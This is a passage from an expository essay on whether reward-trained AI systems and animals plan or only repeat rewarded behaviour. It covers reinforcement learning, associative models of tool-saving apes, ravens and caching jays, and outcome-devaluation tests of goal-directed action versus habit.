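# Planning, counterfactual thought and intention in humans and in AI systems trained by reward

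## The claim that people look ahead and reward-trained systems do not

Planning is coming up with possible courses of action, evaluating their predicted consequences, and choosing one. Someone who has to catch a flight, for example, compares what the train and the taxi cost and how late each might run, then picks one before leaving the house. Psychologists use the broader term prospection for representing and evaluating possible futures of any kind. Many writers hold that this ability separates people from artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained by reward. On this view, people act on representations of what might happen, while a reward-trained system only repeats what was rewarded before. If so, that counts against treating such systems as agents, and perhaps against giving them moral status, which a being has when its interests matter morally for its own sake.

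The picture of a creature that repeats what paid off is older than computers. It comes from experiments on animal learning.

### Conditioning

Conditioning is learning in which pairings of events, or the consequences of acts, change how an animal responds. In Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, the animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before food arrived, regardless of what they did, and in time they salivated at the bell. In instrumental conditioning, the animal learns from the outcomes of its own acts. Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner used rewards and punishments to teach cats, pigeons and other animals to unlock boxes and play games. Animals repeat behaviour that succeeds and abandon behaviour that fails, a principle Thorndike called the law of effect.

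In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) uses a lever to show why Pavlovian and instrumental learning are different abilities. Suppose an animal capable only of Pavlovian learning happens to press a lever and food follows. It can learn that presses predict food, and it will expect a meal the next time the lever goes down, but this knowledge doesn't motivate it to press again. An animal capable of instrumental learning does press again, because pressing had good effects. Strengthening the links between neurons that fire together is enough for simple Pavlovian learning, whereas instrumental learning needs some way for the consequences of an act to feed back into later behaviour. Bees and crabs are capable of both. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is capable of Pavlovian learning, but the surveys Godfrey-Smith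 relies on report no instrumental learning in it.

Not everyone draws such a sharp distinction between learning from reward and learning by association. The biologist Björn Brembs points out that an animal that presses a lever more and more often may have associated the experience of pressing with food, much as a dog associates a bell with food. Godfrey-Smith agrees that experimenters have trouble telling the two apart, but he maintains that they differ in principle, since an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad could still learn that one event follows another.

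### Reinforcement learning and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods by which a system learns from a numerical reward how to act to gain more reward over time. In the standard vocabulary, set out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the learner is called the agent. At each moment the agent is in a state, which includes any information relevant to the problem, such as a position in a maze. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a single number, the reward, and puts the agent in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. A policy can be probabilistic. For example, it might choose a favourite restaurant nine times in ten and another restaurant the tenth.

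The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. Engineers usually give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the value of the present state. Reward and value can differ. Haas gives the example of making coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Grinding the beans is no pleasure in itself, but it has a high value because it leads to the drink.

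How does an agent learn values it does not yet know? Work on conditioning supplied a clue. Rewards drove learning only when the animal could not already predict them, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built a model of Pavlovian learning around the gap between the outcome an animal expects and the outcome it gets. A common RL rule has the same form:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the current estimate of a state's value, r is the reward just received, and V′ is the estimated value of the next state. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received plus the reward now expected and the reward expected before. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate.

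In one example, a state always yields a reward of 10 and no state follows it, so the term γV′ is zero. α is 0.1, and the agent starts with an estimate of zero.

| Visit | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 2.71 |

The error shrinks by a tenth with each visit. After n visits the estimate is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 9.95 after fifty. Value also spreads backward. If a corridor with no reward of its own leads to this state, then with γ = 0.9 the agent's next walk down it produces an error of 0.9 × 2.71, or about 2.44, and the corridor's value rises from zero to about 0.24. Haas explains this step with a weather forecast. Someone who on Monday gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday only 60%, can already revise Monday's forecast down without waiting for Saturday.

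Such a value estimates future reward, but it is learned entirely from past rewards. It contains no information about how the reward will arrive. The number 2.71, for example, does not show whether the reward is food or water, or what produces it. Engineers call this kind of learning model-free because, unlike model-based methods, it uses no explicit model of what actions lead to.

People also learn this way, at least in part. In the 1990s researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys' brains closely tracks the prediction error in the rule above, and later work extended the finding to rodents and humans. According to the encyclopedia, later research showed that the dopamine signal carries more than prediction error. Even so, being trained by reward does not by itself distinguish AI systems from people.

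### The training signal and the trained system

In many AI systems the policy sits in a neural network, a large set of simple, connected units. The strengths of the connections are called weights. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights. Engineers can then freeze them, and the network still turns inputs into outputs without receiving any reward. The reward therefore explains why the network has the weights it has, but not what the network computes with them.

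A network trained by reward can learn by a different process from the one that trained it. In one line of work, researchers use a slow RL algorithm to train a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from each step to the next, on many different tasks. They then fix its weights. The network still adapts quickly to the rewards in a new task, and does so "without explicitly implementing an RL algorithm", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

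Critics who compare RL with behaviourism tend to overlook this. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposed that maximising reward could account for the abilities we associate with intelligence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, calls this a "reincarnation of radical behaviourism", after Skinner's doctrine that an organism's genetic and environmental history explains its behaviour and that its psychological states are secondary or irrelevant. He matches stimulus with state, response with action, and reinforcement with reward. *Reward is enough* had denied the likeness because an RL agent may construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists never ruled out such states.

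He has a point about the vocabulary, but the match covers only how engineers pose the problem and score the results. The formal framework of RL allows a policy to be a bare table of stimuli and responses or a long computation that searches through future positions before choosing a move. Finding out which of these a given system runs requires studying that system.

### Two meanings of "intentionality"

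Discussions of whether machines "have intentionality" often confuse two questions, whether a machine has states that are about something and whether it intends to do anything. Philosophers use the word in the first sense. Beliefs, hopes and fears all have intentionality in this sense, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word goes back to the Latin *tendere* and the idea of a mind aimed at an object as a bow aims an arrow, and Franz Brentano brought the concept of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. An intention to do something is only one kind of mental state that is about something, with its own role in bringing about action, and a person can believe it is raining without intending to do anything.

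A system might have states that are about the future and still intend nothing. The value that a reward-trained system stores for a situation is arguably an example, if it is about anything at all, because it represents future reward but does not commit the system to any course of action. Brentano noticed that a thought, unlike a physical act such as kicking, can be directed at something that does not exist. People can love Anna Karenina, and they can think about a holiday that never takes place. A thinker therefore needs no contact with the future to think about it.

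### "Driven by the past" or navigating into the future

In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, a team of psychologists and philosophers proposes that people and intelligent animals use past experience as information about what lies ahead (Seligman, Railton and colleagues, 2013). On this view, people and animals maintain a branching set of prospects, each with an evaluation attached, and select actions in light of their needs and goals. Seligman and colleagues criticize much of psychology for treating them instead like particles, pushed along by past history and present circumstances.

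Behaviourists such as Karl Lashley had resisted this sort of explanation because it seemed to let the future act on the present. Seligman and colleagues think they confused guidance by a representation of a possible future with causation backward in time. Backward causation would be suspect, but the representation exists now and has ordinary causes. They describe the minimal form of such a representation as a conditional, "If X, then Y", meaning that if I do this in these circumstances, that will probably follow. Prospection consists in generating and evaluating such conditionals.

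Much of their evidence comes from rats, which they count as prospecting animals. Lashley trained rats to turn left in a maze for food, then damaged the part of the brain they needed for turning left. If the rats had learned only a movement, they should have stalled at the junction. Instead, they turned 270 degrees to the right and reached the food. This rules out a muscle habit but not model-free learning, because an action in RL can be as abstract as "take the left arm", however the body carries it out. Lashley also reported that rats which escaped from the starting box ran diagonally across the top of the maze, straight to the food. A stored value for each turn would be little help there, but these were chance observations.

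Seligman and colleagues put more weight on avoidance learning. Experimenters sounded a tone and, five seconds later, gave the animal a shock, which it could escape by jumping a barrier. Soon the animals jumped at the tone and were never shocked again, and they kept jumping for hundreds of trials. Behaviourists said that the tone had come to evoke fear and that the animals jumped to make it stop. But the fear should then have faded once no shocks followed the tone, and the jumping should have faded with it. If the animals instead expected jumping to prevent a shock, they should have kept jumping, because every jump confirmed the expectation.

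That result counts against the fear account, but it is weaker evidence for prospection than it appears, because stored values would produce it too. Suppose early shocks have taught an agent that staying put at the tone has a value of −10 and that jumping has a value of 0. It jumps, nothing bad happens, and the prediction error is zero. Since it never stays put, nothing corrects the −10. The agent keeps jumping even though it represents only a low value for staying put, not the shock itself.

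The two accounts are more closely related than the paper's title suggests. Seligman and colleagues say that an organism acquires its conditionals by repeatedly forming an expectation, observing what happens, detecting the discrepancy and revising the expectation to reduce it. The prediction-error rule has the same form, so learning by error correction from past outcomes cannot be what separates creatures that look ahead from creatures that do not. They might differ instead in whether they learn a bare value or a conditional that specifies an outcome.

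In *Prospection by any other name?*, a reply in the same journal, Fukukura, Helzer and Ferguson (2013) agree that prospection matters but deny that psychologists had neglected it. They argue that thinking about the future is consistent with deterministic accounts of the mind, including those on which much of it runs automatically, and that prospection adds little to the case for free will. Ferguson had a stake in the dispute because Seligman and colleagues had quoted a 2000 article by John Bargh and Ferguson as proof that the old framework persisted.

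The critics are right about determinism, and their point also applies to machines. If prospection works by present representations with past causes, then an organism can be wholly determined by its past and still guide its behavior by what it expects. Chance would not set people apart from machines either. *Reply to Comments (2013)*, in the same issue, notes that theories in the natural sciences all involve probabilistic elements, but so do many RL policies.

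### The argument in four premises

The contrast between people and reward-trained systems can now take the form of an argument:

1. Past reward fixes what a reward-trained system does.
2. Representations of possible futures do not guide what past reward fixes.
3. Representations of possible futures do guide human action.
4. Such guidance is a difference in kind, and it matters for agency.

It would follow that people have a kind of agency that reward-trained systems lack. Whether the argument works depends on what "fixes" means. If it means only that past rewards shaped the system, the first premise is close to true by definition, though it leaves out other influences, such as the text that language models learn from before any reward training. But the second premise then looks doubtful, because past causes can build something that represents the future. If "fixes" instead means that the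 system uses only a record of what was rewarded, the second premise is safe, but the first becomes an empirical claim that may be true of one system and false of another.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a picture of the divide that also suggests how something might cross it. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, imagines a tower of creatures that generate options and test them. On the ground floor, Darwinian creatures have designs that natural selection alone tests. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, try out actions one by one and repeat those that bring reinforcement, which works well unless an early error kills them. Popperian creatures preselect. They test options against an "inner environment" that holds information about the outer one, so that, in Karl Popper's phrase, their hypotheses die in their stead. (A further floor belongs to creatures that think with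 tools from their culture, words above all.)

The claim puts people on the Popperian floor and reward-trained systems on the Skinnerian one, but in Dennett's account the upper floors grew out of the lower ones. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps whatever has worked so far, yet it produced animals that look ahead. Anyone who accepts this history must also accept that a process that selects on past success can produce a planner. The analogy does not show whether training by reward has done so.

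Dennett and Godfrey-Smith differ on what a creature must do to count as Popperian. In some discussions Dennett requires only that it not try new behaviour blindly, so he includes fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that this is too lenient, because even Pavlovian conditioning can filter which behaviours an animal tries. He requires something inside the creature that assesses an action's consequences before the creature performs it. He is sure only that people meet this test, though he thinks some mammals and birds might. The stricter test is more useful for AI, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest stored value would pass the lenient one by discarding bad options in advance, even though it doesn't work out any consequences.

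Dennett later stressed the cases in between. His *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) calls his creatures "cartoons or caricatures" and describes animals that rank their options by an immediate feeling of attraction or disgust. A rat that falls sick after a meal can learn in a single trial to avoid food with that taste or smell. Dennett regards this as an improvement with a Popperian rationale, but one that relies on a simple, easily tricked substitute for a model of the world. Godfrey-Smith's test excludes the rat if the smell alone turns it away, with no prediction that eating would make it ill.

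## Preparing for the future without imagining it

An animal that doesn't assess consequences in advance fails Godfrey-Smith's test, but it can still do things today that benefit it tomorrow. Apes have saved a tool for fourteen hours until they could use it, and jays have stored food in a room where they had previously gone without breakfast. Whether this behavior shows foresight depends partly on how much conditioning can achieve, and conditioning can produce much more than repeated lever presses.

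### How a tool becomes worth taking

Food is rewarding from birth, but many useful acts bring no food immediately. Animals can learn such acts through conditioned reinforcement. A neutral event that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding, and the animal then learns acts that lead only to that event. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a click before food and will learn to do things that produce only the click.

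The same process can be mistaken for concern for others. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, uses it to reinterpret an experiment on generosity in chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee chose between tokens of two colours, one that brought food only to the chooser and one that also fed a neighbour. The chimpanzees favoured the token that fed both, but chose at random when no neighbour was there, and the experimenters took this as a sign of sensitivity to others' needs. However, the food was banana wrapped in noisy paper. The chimpanzees heard rustling just before every mouthful, so the sound may have become rewarding, and the token that fed both produced two bursts of it.

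Lind, a zoologist, used a learning model that he and two colleagues had published in 2016. It has two memories. One stores v, the value of making a particular response to a particular stimulus, and corresponds to instrumental learning. The other stores w, the value of the stimulus itself, and corresponds to Pavlovian learning. Suppose an animal meets stimulus S, responds with behaviour B and so arrives at a new stimulus S′. It then updates both memories:

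v(S→B) ← v(S→B) + α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

w(S) ← w(S) + α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone. Each bracket is a prediction error, and α is again the learning rate. A third formula turns values into choices:

Probability of B given S = exp(βv(S→B)) / Σ exp(βv(S→B′))

The sum runs over all the behaviours B′ open to the animal. If β is zero, the animal picks among them at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the one with the highest value.

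For example, a raven may have to pick up a stone, reach a box and drop the stone in to release food. In Lind's simulations, α is 0.2, β is 1, the food has a value of 6 and every v starts at 1. The figures below use the same values, with every w starting at 0 and without the small penalty that Lind attached to each act.

On the first trial, taking the stone leads only to the box, which has no value yet, so the value of taking the stone drops from 1 to 0.8. Dropping the stone in the box yields food, so the value of using the stone rises from 1 to 2, and the box itself acquires a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the prediction error is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The value of taking the stone rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, to 0.88, before any food appears on that trial.

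| Trials completed | Value of the box (w) | Value of using the stone (v) | Value of taking the stone (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 2.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 3.44 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 5.16 | 3.15 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

The stone gains its own w in the same way, so an act that merely leads to finding stones would gain value next.

The raven is then offered the stone along with three useless objects. If it has already handled each useless object five times without reward, the value of taking one has fallen from 1 to 0.33. After eight trials with the stone, the raven picks the stone about 85% of the time, compared with 25% before training. After 35 trials, it also chooses the stone about fifty times as often as a piece of food with a value of 2, which looks like self-control.

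Without w, the chain never forms. Taking the stone brings no immediate food, so its value falls to 0.17 after eight trials. In Lind's simulations without w, the animals did not learn to choose the right object and took the morsel more and more often.

### Apes that save tools and ravens that trade

Lind applied the model to two well-known studies. In the earlier one, *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call tested bonobos and orangutans (five of each, according to Scientific American). The apes first learned to get a treat from an apparatus by inserting a tube. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and laid out the tube with three useless objects. Once an ape had chosen, they ushered it into a waiting room, removed whatever it had left behind and let it back in an hour later. It could get the treat only if it had carried the tube out and back.

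An ape choosing at random would take the right tool a quarter of the time. The apes did better than that both after one hour and after fourteen hours. They also succeeded with a second tool, a hook for pulling in a bottle, when they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out conditioning with a further experiment. New apes found a treat waiting if they came back with the hook, but they had no use for the hook itself. Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that two of the apes never brought it and two others seldom did. The argument was that if reward alone had taught the earlier apes to carry tools, these apes should have learned to do so too. Lind replies that the two conditions differed in more than the need to plan. The earlier apes had used the hook to get food, which would give it a high value, whereas the new apes faced a long delay between picking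 up the hook and getting the treat. Conditioning would also produce poor results with such a delay and without that earlier use.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave five ravens similar tests. Ravens hide food for later, but Kabadayi explained in Spokane Public Radio's *Ravens surprise scientists by showing they can plan* (2017) that birds might be biologically wired to do that. The experimenters therefore chose tasks that ravens do not perform in the wild. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They also spent five minutes with the objects later used as distractors and received no reward for handling them.

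In the main test, a raven chose from the useful object and three distractors, then waited fifteen minutes for the chance to use it. The ravens picked the right tool about 80% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. After a 17-hour delay, they picked it nearly 90% of the time, according to National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017). In another version, the experimenters added a small piece of food to the choices, lowering chance to 20%, and the ravens still mostly chose the tool or the bottle cap.

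Lind's model can easily account for a delay of 17 hours because the values are long-term memories. A raven that has learned to trade bottle caps still remembers the next day what they are worth, so the delay is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem.

Lind simulated 500 animals for each study. Like the real animals, they chose useful objects over distractors. The simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes, as in the experiments, because the ravens had more training and had learned that the distractors were worthless. The simulation also reproduced the ravens' lower scores when food was among the options and their nearly perfect scores when Kabadayi and Osvath removed the delay, so that a correct choice was rewarded immediately.

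The simulations did not fully match the animals' behaviour. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had grown up among people and experiments. In the bottle-cap task, the real birds' dip was larger than the simulated one. The fit was worst when the new apes had no use for the hook, which they brought back even less often than the model predicted. Lind did not know the animals' starting values, so even close numerical agreement would mean little. The same learning parameters worked for both species, which supports the model, but the result shows only that conditioning could have produced the behaviour.

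### A contender, but not the default

Osvath and Kabadayi had already replied to other critics in *Contrary to the gospel, ravens do plan flexibly* (2018). They hold that an animal plans flexibly when its decisions concern "futures outside one's current sensory scope" and it is not predisposed to perform the task. Lind points out that his simulated ravens plan by that definition, although the model cannot simulate outcomes or reorganise what it has learned. The definition specifies what an animal achieves but not how. If planning requires evaluating predicted consequences, the simulated ravens do not plan, and the real ones may not either.

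Lind finds it odd that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at chess and Go, while many researchers who study animals dismiss it as too simple. The comparison makes associative learning look stronger than it is, because the Go program he cites combined what it had learned with a search through possible moves, and his own model does no searching.

Some researchers would conclude that the apes and ravens did not plan, citing Morgan's canon, a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. Heyes defends associative explanations but rejects this rule. She thinks researchers should always consider associative learning, because it occurs in every major group of vertebrates, including humans, where it contributes even to the sense of being in control of one's actions. But she doesn't think they should prefer it by default.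 Evolution gives no general reason to do so, since a large brain, or close relatives that reason, can make reasoning the more likely explanation. Simplicity doesn't either, because an explanation can be simple in one respect, such as the number of processes it assumes, and demanding in another, such as the load it puts on memory. Heyes wants researchers to specify both accounts in enough detail that they predict different results, and then test them.

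*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind, run by a team that included both believers and sceptics. The team wanted to remove a weakness of the earlier studies, in which only one of the objects on offer had ever earned a reward, so an animal could pass just by always valuing that object highly. An earlier study of children under five shows why this matters. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued, only one of which would solve it. They chose at random, even though they clearly remembered the problem.

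The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practised a fixed sequence with the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it chose among the three tools, a ball and a piece of food, and ten minutes after that it could return to the tube. In the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others. The stick had the strongest record of reward, so a crow that followed fixed values should have kept taking it. Three of the four crows that reached this stage instead chose the right tool on nine, seven and seven trials out of ten. The fourth chose correctly on three, compared with two expected by chance.

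That result could still be explained by tool values that depend on which apparatus the crow remembers, though not by fixed ones. The crows already knew which tool worked on which apparatus, so remembering the platform might make the stone attractive even if the crow wasn't thinking about the next visit. Boeckle and colleagues consider an associative explanation unlikely but accept that they cannot exclude it. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses, because a crow preparing for a later visit should then take the food.

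### Needs the animal does not yet feel

People can prepare for needs they do not yet feel, as when someone who has just finished a large dinner buys bread for breakfast. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, other animals cannot do this. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, counts the results from apes, ravens and jays as evidence against the hypothesis, but the ape and raven studies are weak evidence because they did not separate present from future needs. The animals presumably wanted the treats both when they chose a tool and when they used it.

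Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, came closer. For six days their jays spent each morning in one of two compartments. One provided breakfast, and the other provided no food for two hours. Food was freely available for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening the jays could store food in both compartments for the first time. The eight birds stored an average of about 16 items where they had gone hungry and about 5 where they had eaten, according to Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*. In a second experiment, each compartment always provided a different food at breakfast. The jays tended to store each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

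Correia, Dickinson and Clayton took another approach in the same year. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but still wants others. The experimenters used this to make scrub-jays want one food when storing and a different one when recovering their stores. They reported that the birds stored what they would want later, even when they had little desire for it at the time. Cheke and Clayton later reported the same of Eurasian jays.

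*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) details an associative explanation that could also account for these results. A jay that recovers a food it now wants may remember storing it, and the good outcome then strengthens the act of storing that food in that place. Both experiments ran for several rounds, so the birds could have learned from the first recovery what to store in the next round. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis also disputed the scrub-jay result itself, arguing that the birds had not preferred the food that would become more desirable.

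Learning at recovery cannot explain Raby's experiments, because the jays had never stored or recovered food in those compartments before the test. The jays might instead tend to spread each food evenly across places, which would limit how much any one thief could take. Wild American crows carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay with this tendency would put peanuts where it had found none, without anticipating what it would get for breakfast.

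Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which foresight and evening out past supplies should lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, while two foods alternated daily. A compartment might therefore offer peanuts on the first visit, macadamia nuts on the second and peanuts on the third. A bird that followed the sequence would expect macadamias next and store peanuts there, while one that evened out past supplies would store macadamias, since it had found them there only once. The jays did neither and spread what they stored about equally over the compartments, both in this experiment and in a second one that alternated food with no food.

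Other results are also mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the breakfast experiment did not replicate in Canada jays. Davies and Clayton (2024) report in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* that squirrel monkeys have passed tests of preparing for future needs, while rats and rhesus macaques have failed them. Scrub-jays also seem indifferent to how soon they will get their food back. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, they stored as much in trays they got back after 49 hours as in trays they got back after one hour. They may like both delays equally, or they may not represent the delay at all.

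### Simulated jays

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built two kinds of simulated jay and tested them on 28 published experiments. Both kinds become hungry for particular foods and remember what they stored, where, and how long ago. One kind plans before storing food. It searches its memory for similar occasions, replays what happened next and takes the outcome into account.

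The other kind is model-free. It has a stored preference for putting each food in each place, which strengthens when it recovers good food and weakens when it finds the food spoiled or gone. Being hungry for a food also slowly strengthens the preference for storing that food in whatever places are available.

The recovery rule works over long delays because the sight of a storage tray revives the memory of the food in it. That memory reactivates the connections that led the bird to store the food, so success or failure can change them days later. The hunger rule accounts for Raby's result. A simulated jay that spends hungry mornings in one compartment comes to prefer storing food there, and it acts on that preference in the evening without representing the next morning. Nothing has rewarded it for storing food there, so this goes beyond ordinary conditioning. It is more like an inborn disposition,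 which could have evolved because birds that had it went hungry less often.

An earlier model gets a similar result another way. *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds* (Brea and Gerstner, 2019) describes simulated jays that become less inclined to store a food where it is plentiful, just as there is no point in hiding pine seeds in a pine tree.

Across the 28 experiments, the simulated model-free jays matched the data at least as well as the simulated planning jays. This result is less decisive than it may seem because Brea and colleagues fitted the models to each experiment separately, and versions with the same settings throughout could not capture how much the experiments differed. They also acknowledge that there are other ways to model a jay that plans.

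The simulations also cast doubt on what a failed replication shows. The model-free jays reproduced the main statistical results only about half the time with as many birds as the original studies used, and 85–90% of the time with ten times as many. The failed replication in Canada jays used six birds, which may have been too few.

### What behaviour can settle

Behaviour can rule out a mechanism that is described precisely enough to predict what it would produce. The crows' choices rule out fixed values for tools, and Raby's jays cannot have learned from recovering food they had never stored. Neither result shows that the birds planned, because a richer associative account could explain the same behaviour. Lind's update rules closely resemble those of some RL systems, so an artificial agent that gives up a small reward now for a larger one later may also do so without representing the later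 reward.

Failure is hard to interpret too. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give the example of gibbons, which did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick and drag food towards them, and seemed not to understand the problem. But gibbons' hands are poorly shaped for lifting things off the ground, and when experimenters raised the objects to shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as other apes.

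Brea and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, in which their planning and model-free jays should behave differently, and they expect a moderate number of birds to be enough to tell the two apart. Lind recommends withholding rewards during the test so that an animal cannot learn the right answer from them. Experimenters already withhold rewards when they change how much an animal wants an outcome and then check whether it still performs the act that used to produce that outcome.

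## Goal-directed action and habit

The method of changing how much an animal wants an outcome, and then watching what it does, grew out of a dispute about how rats learn mazes. According to the dominant theories of learning in the first half of the twentieth century, training ties a stimulus to a response, and each rewarded run strengthens the tie until the sight of a junction is enough to trigger the correct turn. Theorists liked to compare the animal to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how the psychologist Edward Tolman criticized this view of the rat as responding "helplessly" to stimuli. Tolman thought that the rat builds a map of the maze, which psychologists now call a cognitive map, and uses it to find its way.

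The classic evidence was latent learning. Experimenters let rats wander through a maze with no food. When food later appeared at one spot, these rats learned to reach it faster than rats new to the maze. If reward alone could strengthen a response, the unrewarded wandering should have taught them nothing.

An experiment with a lever gives stronger evidence, since the experienced rats may only have been calmer in a familiar place. Experimenters trained thirsty rats to press the lever, some for water and others for a sodium solution. They then deprived both groups of salt and let them press again, though the lever now delivered nothing. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more. During training they had been thirsty but not short of salt, so a single stored value for pressing would have reflected only how well the drink relieved thirst. They had evidently learned something about the drink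 itself.

Another drawback of mazes was that rats may have special abilities for navigation, or may simply approach places they associate with food. Researchers therefore switched to experiments with levers and adopted a definition of goal-directed action that doesn't involve maps.

### Belief and desire

An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the agent has learned the action causes and on how much the agent currently wants that outcome. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson described this in terms of belief and desire in 1990. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates their view that an animal's action should be explained in terms of mental states only if experiments show that it comes from a rational combination of a desire and a belief about what the action causes. A rat whose lever pressing is goal-directed wants food and believes that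 pressing brings food. It would have no reason to press if it didn't want food, or to press rather than scratch if it didn't believe that pressing brings food. A habit is a response that the situation triggers regardless of how much the agent currently wants the outcome.

Outcome devaluation tests whether a desire for the outcome drives the action. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, with no lever present, experimenters feed the rat the same food and inject the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Once the rat refuses the food, they return it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count its presses.

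The lever must deliver no food during the test because a rat that relied only on stored values would also stop pressing if the food kept coming. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 6, the food is now worth −4 to the rat, and the learning rate is 0.2. The first press that produces food lowers the stored value to 6 + 0.2 × (−4 − 6) = 4, and three more bring it down to about 0.1. Ordinary error correction would reduce pressing even if the rat didn't know what pressing leads to. When the lever delivers nothing, the rat never experiences a press followed by food that disgusts it, so it has to combine what it learned separately, that pressing produces the food and that the food is bad. Its pressing will fade anyway without reward, so the experimenters compare it with rats that still like the food.

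A drop in pressing could still have another cause, such as a general loss of appetite. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) describes how Adams and Dickinson controlled for this in 1981. They gave rats two kinds of pellet, one for pressing and one regardless of what the rats did. The rats pressed less when the experimenters had devalued the pellet earned by pressing than when they had devalued the other one.

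In 1982 Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, varying the amount of training, and then devalued the food. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Smith and Graybiel (2014) report in *Investigating habits* that researchers came to treat this persistence as the defining feature of a habit.

The test can also miss goal-directed action. Heyes and Dickinson point out that when experimenters make a hungry rat thirsty, it works harder for sugar water and less for dry pellets only if it has already tasted both while thirsty. A rat without that experience would fail the test even though it knows what the lever does. This also limits what the desire consists in, because the rat has to learn by tasting sugar water while thirsty that it helps, and does not work this out from its thirst alone.

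### Does the animal know what its act does?

Contingency degradation tests whether a rat believes that pressing a lever causes food. Suppose the rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in each second that it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenters then start giving free pellets, so that the chance is also 5% in each second without a press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that keeps track of what its pressing causes should therefore press less, while a rat whose pressing gets stronger whenever food follows should carry on.

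This is weaker evidence than devaluation, because the rat keeps receiving food while it adjusts. An animal that stored one value for pressing and another for waiting would also press less as the value of waiting caught up with that of pressing. The devaluation test avoids this problem. It also bears on belief, because a rat can hardly respond to a particular food losing its value unless it has learned which act produces that food.

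Pigeons show how an animal can behave without believing that its action brings about the outcome. If a small light regularly comes on before food, a pigeon will peck at the light, even though pecking achieves nothing. Experimenters can then cancel the food whenever the bird pecks. In one pigeon's record, described by Heyes and Dickinson, the bird pecked and lost its food until the light no longer signalled a meal and the pecking died away. Food then followed the light again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in forty trials.

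The critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that such animals might reasonably believe that approaching food works, since they sometimes get it anyway. Chicks in a similar experiment still reached their food bowl about 30% of the time. But Heyes and Dickinson reply that the timing doesn't fit this explanation. The pigeon resumes pecking because holding back has just brought it food, and a bird with the relevant belief would do the opposite.

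Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in *Hierarchical Action Control* that Pavlovian responses like this one often weaken when the food loses its value. A pigeon might therefore pass a devaluation test without knowing what its pecking does, which is a good reason to require both criteria.

### What turns an action into a habit

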